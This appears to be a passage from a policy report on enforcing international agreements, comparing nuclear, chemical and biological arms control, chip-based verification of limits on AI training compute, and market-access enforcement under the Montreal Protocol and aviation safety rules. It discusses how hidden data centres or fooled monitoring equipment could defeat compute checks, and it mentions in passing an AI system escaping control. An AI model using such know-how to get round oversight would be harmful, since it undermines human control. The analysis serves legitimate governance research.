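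The United States left the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The delay fits this criticism, but it also reflects how poor the available penalty was. Leaving the treaty allowed the United States to build the banned missiles, but it also allowed Russia to deploy them openly.

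New START broke down in stages. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in April 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that it couldn't admit American inspectors to nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

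Coe and Vaynman's theory describes almost exactly this fear. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, so information about such bases had obvious military value. But suspending the treaty also served Putin's aim of imposing consequences on the West for supporting Ukraine.

Russia also stopped providing data and notifications, although it promised to stay within the treaty's limits (U.S. State Department, 2025). In response, the United States withheld its own twice-yearly data, notifications about nuclear forces and measurements from missile tests, and suspended Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. This punishment was proportionate, but it didn't bring the inspectors back. It left both sides relying mainly on satellites and spies, and satellites can't count the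 warheads inside a missile.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

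The Trump administration wants any new agreement to address China's growing arsenal. China has more than 600 warheads and insists that the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, make deep cuts first. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Trump, Xi and Putin discussed the subject in Shenzhen on November 19 but agreed only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

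Washington and Moscow were able to limit the largest nuclear arsenals for decades without China, whose own arsenal was small. As that arsenal grew, a treaty that bound only the two of them became harder to defend in the United States. This supports the claim that capable outsiders can undo an agreement, though the war in Ukraine had ended New START's inspections before China's absence became the main dispute.

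### The ban on chemical weapons

An international inspectorate can check compliance with bans that cover many countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks chemical plants and watches members destroy their stockpiles. Its inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both had missed the final deadline of 2012, and neither suffered any serious penalty.

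Inspectors can confirm that a declared stockpile has been destroyed more easily than they can prove that no undeclared weapons exist. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

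A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW searches any site in the other member's territory at short notice. The accused member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so no great power can veto it alone. The host may cover equipment or limit access to protect unrelated secrets, much as the INF negotiators limited what inspectors saw at Votkinsk.

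No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser risks revealing its intelligence sources and inviting a search of its own sites in return. If the inspectors arrive too late or look in the wrong building, their report may make a guilty state look innocent. The procedure may still deter some violations, but its deterrent effect weakens the longer it goes unused.

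Syria tested the convention more directly. It was not a member in August 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's protector, worked out a plan with Washington for Syria to join the convention and disarm. Although Syria was in a civil war, all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared had left the country by June 2014.

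The Syrian government had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint United Nations and OPCW inquiry that had assigned blame. OPCW members got around the veto the next year by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. The United States twice bombed Syrian targets in response to chemical attacks, the second time with Britain and France. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

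The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons removed most of Syria's known chemical weapons stockpile while the United States and Russia were working together, but it could do little about Syria's violations once Russia protected Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same problem with Iran.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. Members can consult one another or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, which was an official sponsor of the treaty along with the United States and Britain, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, many at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. They developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

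In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Other countries had no right to inspect the laboratory, so they could not settle the matter. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

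Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, largely to protect its research on defences against biological weapons. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system, partly out of concern for companies' trade secrets.

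The chemical weapons ban has done better than the biological weapons treaty, but inspectors may not be the reason, because states choose which weapons to open to inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stockpiles. Soviet leaders valued biological weapons enough to break a treaty they had sponsored, so they might have rejected a stricter one or hidden their laboratories from inspectors. Comparing the two treaties therefore doesn't show whether inspectors would have stopped them.

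Rivals' willingness to accept inspections depends on more than a weapon's military value. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and still resisted inspections, while the INF Treaty allowed inspections of missiles that both superpowers considered important. A missile is large and its length can help identify it, whereas an anthrax culture fits in a vial and the equipment that grows it may also make vaccines. Inspectors checking for biological weapons would have to see much more of a country's laboratories to be equally sure that it was complying.

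The Soviet case does show how much can go undiscovered without inspectors. One of the largest known violations of any arms treaty went on for 14 years before a defector exposed it. Inspections could at least have forced the Soviet Union either to hide the violation more carefully or to refuse access openly, and a refusal would have warned other countries.

Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons often point out that AI is mostly civilian and hard to detect. In both respects it is closer to biology than to missiles. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow more transparency in AI the more dangerous they think it is. This may hold for shared dangers, such as an AI system that escapes everyone's control. But if governments mainly see AI as a source of military advantage, greater danger will give them more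 reason to demand to inspect their rivals and more secrets to protect from inspectors at home.

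## How rules on AI computing power could be checked

An AI model is easy to hide, but the chips needed to train a frontier model fill large buildings and draw at least 10 megawatts of power. Most proposals for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI therefore start with the chips. These proposals usually set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a training run or a group of chips.

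### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three tasks. Inspectors must keep the chips they already monitor within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Keeping monitored chips within the rules requires the most help from the inspected state, which has to let foreigners into its data centres. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could insist that the operator switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work whatever the threshold, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building at once. But it would end the AI services the chips provide, and Barnett expects that losing those services would make restraint much more costly.

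New chips could be monitored by tracking each one from the factory to a declared data centre. This depends less on the inspected state than on the few countries that make the chips. Inspectors would need access to China's chip factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and expect this to remain true for some years.

Chips already sold are a separate problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so older chips would still matter even after newer ones vastly outnumbered them.

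Koopmanschap and Barten think finding undeclared chips is the task most likely to fail. Satellites can photograph data centres in any country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires help from its power companies.

Business records also help. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster and does not show that one exists.

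Satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. A site with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

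There are also far more small sites than large ones. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A screening method that flags 1 percent of innocent sites would raise about 10 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres, but 200 among 20,000 smaller ones.

Deliberate hiding lowers confidence in detecting data centres of any size, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend relying mainly on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They add that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a forbidden project may not need a large building.

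### Why a fixed threshold weakens

MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and let owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. On paper, an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft uses. Suppose that it manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, about 40 percent of that. The length of a training run is then

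time = total operations / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

A run of 10^24 operations takes about 3 days on 10,000 H100s and about 5 years on 16. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore makes a forbidden run impractically slow. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the 16 chips because they assume faster, lower-precision calculations.

Better algorithms shorten these times. If efficiency triples every year, after three years a developer needs only 1/27 of the computation to train an equally capable model. The 16 chips could do it in about 67 days. The run would use only 3.7 × 10^22 operations, far below the banned level. It would still be large enough to require approval under the draft, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

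The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves.

| Efficiency gain each year | Time for 16 H100s after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 18 months |
| 2 times | about 7 months |
| 3 times | about 67 days |
| 6 times | about 8 days |

A yearly tripling is close to the usual estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times.

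Algorithmic efficiency may improve more slowly for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The researchers retrained small models with particular innovations removed and added estimates from other research, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the progress they could explain came from methods that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. But their experiments used far less than 10^24 operations, so the right rate for the 16 chips is probably between 1.5 and 3 times a year.

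A fixed threshold therefore weakens over time, though how fast is uncertain. Governments could keep lowering it, but each reduction would cover smaller facilities, which are harder to find. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

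A higher threshold is easier to enforce at first. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban only runs above 10^27 operations. Such a run would take 10,000 H100s about eight years, so a violator who wanted to finish sooner would need a much larger site, which satellites could probably find. But if efficiency tripled every year, the eight years would shrink to about three and a half months after three years. A higher threshold also permits more dangerous models from the start.

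### Layers of verification

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they were used for. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator records how it used its chips. Inspectors then check the records and work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

In the example above, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of those hours to rule out one such run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99 percent.

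Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that could each provide separate evidence.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Rivals may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
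| Physical sensors | Meters check whether the declared work explains the power used | Inspectors need a computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

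Several imperfect layers of verification can together strongly deter violations. If each of the six layers independently had a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 95 percent. For the three that rely on people and intelligence agencies, which governments could start using soonest, the chance would be 78 percent. But those three may fail together, because a small, loyal team would be hard for any of them to expose.

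Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. In three months, 5,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 16 times MIRI's limit. A rule as strict as MIRI's would therefore need checks that can detect smaller projects than these.

### Chips that report on their own use

Hardware that proves compliance without revealing anything else would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has made arms control rare. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. This second processor would sign records of the chip's work with a secret key.

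Each AI chip could be fitted with a device that signs records of the chip's computation, using a key kept in a sealed enclosure. Combining records from many chips could prove that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or the model itself. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. The design would be public so that rival governments could look for hidden flaws. The device could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip unless its owner installed an update every three months.

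Nobody has finished such a device. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early ones may be less secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most, such as tamper-resistant counters of computation, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If efficiency tripled every year in the meantime, the computation needed for a given capability would fall at least 400-fold.

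Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also suggest limiting the speed of the cables between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but couldn't efficiently train a large one together. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so the limit may become less useful.

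Checking a chip's location is simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The location doesn't show what the chip is computing, though. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network activity with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who doesn't.

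Two rival governments may not trust any processor that the other has handled. To get around this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes devices that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record a digital fingerprint of the data passing through. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it in a secure facility. The design is still a proposal, but the paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

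Cryptographic proofs, which let a computer show mathematically that it performed a calculation as claimed, are further off. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers must solve before such proofs become practical for AI.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often take the place of these tools until they are ready. But giving inspectors wide access would expose more of a data centre's secrets.

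### Losses that would be hard to reverse

Waiting for better hardware is risky if governments lose control of AI in the meantime. According to Barnett, if someone found a way to fool the monitoring equipment, inspectors could recover by demanding fuller access or having the chips switched off. Barnett thinks recovery would be difficult if governments lost track of existing chips or chip production, or if methods for training a model across many small clusters spread.

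Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers can't unlearn a more efficient method. Training also leaves copies of a model on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor even the small clusters that could run the model, which might be hopeless if the developer had released the weights.

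These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's draft, favours acting early. But the distinction between hardware and knowledge is persuasive. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a lost stockpile gradually matters less, while a published algorithm or stolen model can last indefinitely.

Barnett therefore recommends steps that would keep a later halt possible without starting one now. For example, governments could record who owns AI chips and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. A drawback is that these steps would leave more of the world's computing power with a few large companies. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification itself can concentrate information and power.

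### Objections to relying on computing power

Even a perfect count of operations would be a poor measure of danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers questions, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Ansari describes other gaps, such as transferring abilities from a large model to a smaller one. MIRI's draft closes one gap by setting a stricter limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models.

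Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they defend computation as "an available proxy". That defence is reasonable when a threshold decides only which models need safety tests, because the tests can then show that a large model is harmless. It is weaker when training above the threshold is banned. In both cases, the threshold would not cover a dangerous model that took little computation to train.

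Legal and political barriers may also stop a monitoring system before technical ones do. Militaries may refuse to open their data centres. In the United States, the government might have to compensate companies if it took their chips to move them into monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse these barriers or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

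The dispute over tracking chips suggests that commercial resistance can be the first obstacle. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

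Remote control of chips would meet stronger resistance. If the US government could switch off chips in another country, that country's companies and public services would depend on its goodwill. Ansari expects many governments to find this unacceptable. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details, and a violator's allies could protect it by withholding approval.

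## How market access has been used to enforce ozone and aviation rules

A government that can't inspect or switch off a foreign company's equipment can still bar the company from its market. States with large markets have enforced rules on ozone-damaging chemicals and the safety of foreign airlines this way. Both sets of rules apply almost everywhere, and neither depends on military threats.

### How a trade ban changes the choice

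A trade ban works better as more states join it. Suppose that 21 states trade with one another and that each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side. Following a rule costs each state 6 more than the state itself gains from doing so, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. If k of the other 20 states have joined, a state that stays out loses k in trade. A state that joins pays 6 and loses its trade with the remaining 20 − k. Joining is cheaper when

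6 + (20 − k) < k, which means that k must be greater than 13.

With five members, an outsider would lose 21 by joining and 5 by staying out, so no other state joins. Once 14 states have joined, each outsider does better by joining, and when every state has joined, no trade is lost. If trade is unevenly distributed among states, a few states with about two-thirds of the market could have the same effect as 14 equal ones.

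The number of members needed to get the rest to join also depends on the cost of the rule. Twelve are enough if the cost falls from 6 to 2. If it rises above 20, no state will join even when all the others have, because the rule would cost it more than all its trade is worth.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, analyse a more general version of this game. They point out that linking trade to another issue can fail if too few states join to reach the tipping point, or if outsiders retaliate with tariffs, which makes full cooperation harder. One remedy for the first problem is a treaty that imposes nothing until enough states have joined.

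In a laboratory experiment, groups of players tried to link trade to the shared benefit more often when any single player could impose the link, but they coordinated less well. When the link took effect only after enough players had voted for it, groups tried it less often but succeeded more often. The voting arrangement left players better off overall.

The threat of losing market access can change the policy of even the strongest state. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) describes how the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after the World Trade Organization ruled against it. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the presidential election less than a year away. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs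 shortly before the European ones were due to start.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the large European producers kept selling them. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

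The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) made sure that early members wouldn't act alone. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it regulated. It took effect on January 1, 1989. The middle-power proposal for AI uses GDP and population instead of market share.

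Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party was exempt from the bans if it showed that it met the treaty's limits, so the bans penalized countries for exceeding the limits rather than for refusing to sign.

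The treaty's drafters also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts concluded that such a ban was impractical, and members never adopted it.

Poorer countries received easier terms. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years. In 1990 members created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer members' extra costs of complying. By July 2007 it had received $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. China and India had refused to sign in 1987 and joined only after members agreed to create the fund, which suggests that the trade ban alone would not have brought them in.

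The fund also let members withhold money from one another. In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, Victor (1996) found that the treaty's ten-member compliance committee could do little more than discuss violations, publicise them and recommend action. But when members threatened to cut off Mauritania's funding because it hadn't reported its data, Mauritania responded almost at once. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine warned in 1995 that they would miss their targets, and an international environmental fund made its money conditional on the committee's approval of their plans to catch up.

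Victor explains that members unsure they could comply had resisted a tougher procedure. This gentler treatment of members makes sense if the main danger is that they can't comply, but it does little about a member that can comply and chooses not to.

Every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer has begun to recover.

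### The trade ban and the substitutes

Barrett argues that the trade ban was the main incentive to join and comply. The threat was believable because it was in members' own interest to stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members never had to impose the ban. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) studied when states ratified. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that early ratifications led other states to ratify because of the trade restrictions, as the tipping-point model predicts.

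Other scholars attribute the Montreal Protocol's success mostly to cheap substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch, so they stood to gain from a treaty. If so, the protocol succeeded because it required little, and it would be a poor model for harder problems.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international controls largely for profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much and to be harder for competitors to make. Customers wouldn't pay those prices for substitutes while CFCs remained available, so only regulation could create a market for them.

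The historian Edward Parson disputes that DuPont had substitutes ready. In a reply published by Grist (2011), he says the company stopped its research around 1980 and had made no major breakthrough when governments agreed to cut CFCs by half. DuPont had accepted something like a freeze in 1986, but it fought deeper cuts until early 1988. The important advances came after that, in many separate uses of CFCs.

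Patent data support Parson's account. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, compared the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 percent under a second statistical method. The number climbed gradually, whereas it should have jumped immediately after the signing if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

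Still, chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, and companies expected to make them usable with a few years of work. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", because ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were best placed to sell the replacements. The trade ban and the substitutes probably reinforced each other. A binding first cut led companies to develop substitutes, which lowered the cost of the next cut. Members moved from a 50 percent reduction to a complete ban within five years. In the example above, this is like the cost of the rule falling from 6 to 2 while the penalty for staying out keeps growing.

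Rules on testing AI models or guarding their weights could follow a similar path, because developers will look for cheaper ways to comply. A long pause in training, however, has no obvious substitute.

### Secret production of CFC-11

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. All countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses, so its concentration in the air should have fallen at a steady or increasing rate. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The most likely explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 25 percent, although governments were reporting almost no production.

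A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to work out where some of the gas was coming from. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because few stations elsewhere could detect it.

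The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, in foam. Chinese officials questioned the scale of the problem but inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their level before 2013, and global emissions had also dropped sharply.

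China corrected a serious violation without facing a trade ban, because Article 4 applied only to non-parties. There is little sign that Beijing had approved the production. Publicity was enough because the central government gained almost nothing from the cheating and could stop it with modest effort. A government running its own secret programme would have had much more reason to resist.

Detection still took about five years. It was possible only because CFC-11 drifts across borders, where other countries can measure it without China's permission. An illegal AI training run leaves no comparable trace for other countries to measure.

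The affair also exposed weaknesses in how the treaty's members license and report trade. EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes a review of 100 national licensing systems. Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, and about a quarter controlled goods in transit. Since 2019, between 79 and 87 members a year have failed to report where their imports came from. Smugglers of AI chips have exploited similar gaps by sending the chips through third countries.

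### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards for international flights. It audits national regulators and can publicly report serious failings, but it can't ground an airline or fine a government. Under its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, members can enforce the standards indirectly. They must accept another member's safety certificates if that country meets the standards, but they can refuse them if it doesn't.

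The United States began to use this condition systematically in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and puts countries whose regulators don't in Category 2. Airlines from those countries can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. Because the FAA rates the regulator instead of inspecting every foreign aircraft, even a careful airline faces these restrictions if its government is lax.

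In May 2021, the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 after a review between October 2020 and February 2021 found several failures by its aviation agency to meet ICAO standards. The downgrade prevented Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States as travel recovered from the pandemic, while American airlines could keep expanding service between the two countries. Delta also had to remove its code from flights operated by its partner Aeromexico.

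The FAA sent experts to help the Mexican agency fix the problems, and Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023. The FAA restored the top rating that September, after about 28 months. It had also downgraded Mexico for four months in 2010, so the earlier penalty produced a quick correction that didn't last.

The penalty is weaker where less trade is at stake. Thailand had no airline flying to the United States when the FAA downgraded it in December 2015, and it didn't regain Category 1 until April 2025. It responded sooner to pressure from nearby countries. Japan and South Korea had restricted new flights by Thai airlines in 2015 after an ICAO audit, and Thailand resolved ICAO's most serious concern by October 2017. Differences between the Thai and Mexican regulators may explain some of the contrast with Mexico, but airlines and governments have more reason to care about the markets they use.

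The European Union has published its own list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single carrier or every carrier that a country's regulator certifies. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines after a series of accidents. It readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and a few others in 2009, but didn't clear the last Indonesian airlines until 2018. Clearing airlines in stages rewarded the best ones early, while the remaining bans kept pressure on the regulator.

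Aviation penalties have done less to restrain a major power willing to give up access. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western leasing companies cancelled their contracts for several hundred aircraft in Russia. Russia kept the aircraft and registered many of them without valid safety certificates. The EU put 21 Russian airlines on its safety list and the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating, but sanctions had already closed Western airspace to those airlines, so Russia had little access left to lose. It continued to fly the aircraft at home and to friendly countries.

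Other countries can also restrict market access when a powerful state is slow to restrain its own company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and the European Union followed the next day. The FAA initially said it saw no basis for grounding the plane, but grounded it on March 13. The United States had certified the aircraft and was home to its manufacturer, so foreign regulators had more freedom to act than the FAA did. This precedent is encouraging for AI because governments may hesitate to restrain their leading developers.

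### What governments could withhold from AI developers

For AI developers, the closest equivalents to airport access are access to customers, cloud services and chips. A government could forbid companies to sell AI services to its residents unless they meet safety rules. Cloud providers and chip suppliers could refuse to serve a developer that failed a required test. Export controls already restrict chip sales, although more for national advantage than for safety.

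Each method affects different developers. Losing access to the European market of about 450 million people would hurt a company that depends on subscriptions, but not a military laboratory or a company that keeps its best model for internal use. A ban on cloud services affects developers that rent computers but does little to a state that owns them. Withholding chips affects both, but only until they have enough chips or can make substitutes.

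Products made with an untested AI model are also much harder to identify than goods made with CFCs. Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border, and authorities can act against an aircraft when it lands. But if a company abroad used an untested model to design a drug or write software, the importing country might have no way to tell. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a ban on selling it would mostly stop law-abiding businesses.

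Italy has tried to enforce rules on AI companies by restricting access to its market. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check and gave European users a way to object to the use of their data for training. In January 2025 the same regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot after the Chinese company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. People could still download DeepSeek's models. The threat of losing market access had more force against OpenAI because it wanted to keep a European business.

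### The EU's influence on foreign AI rules

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to shape rules abroad through the size of its market. EU rules can spread when companies follow them everywhere because making two versions of a product is too expensive, or when foreign governments copy them. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that the EU's planned AI law would probably spread in both ways in some areas, especially where large American companies sold high-risk systems.

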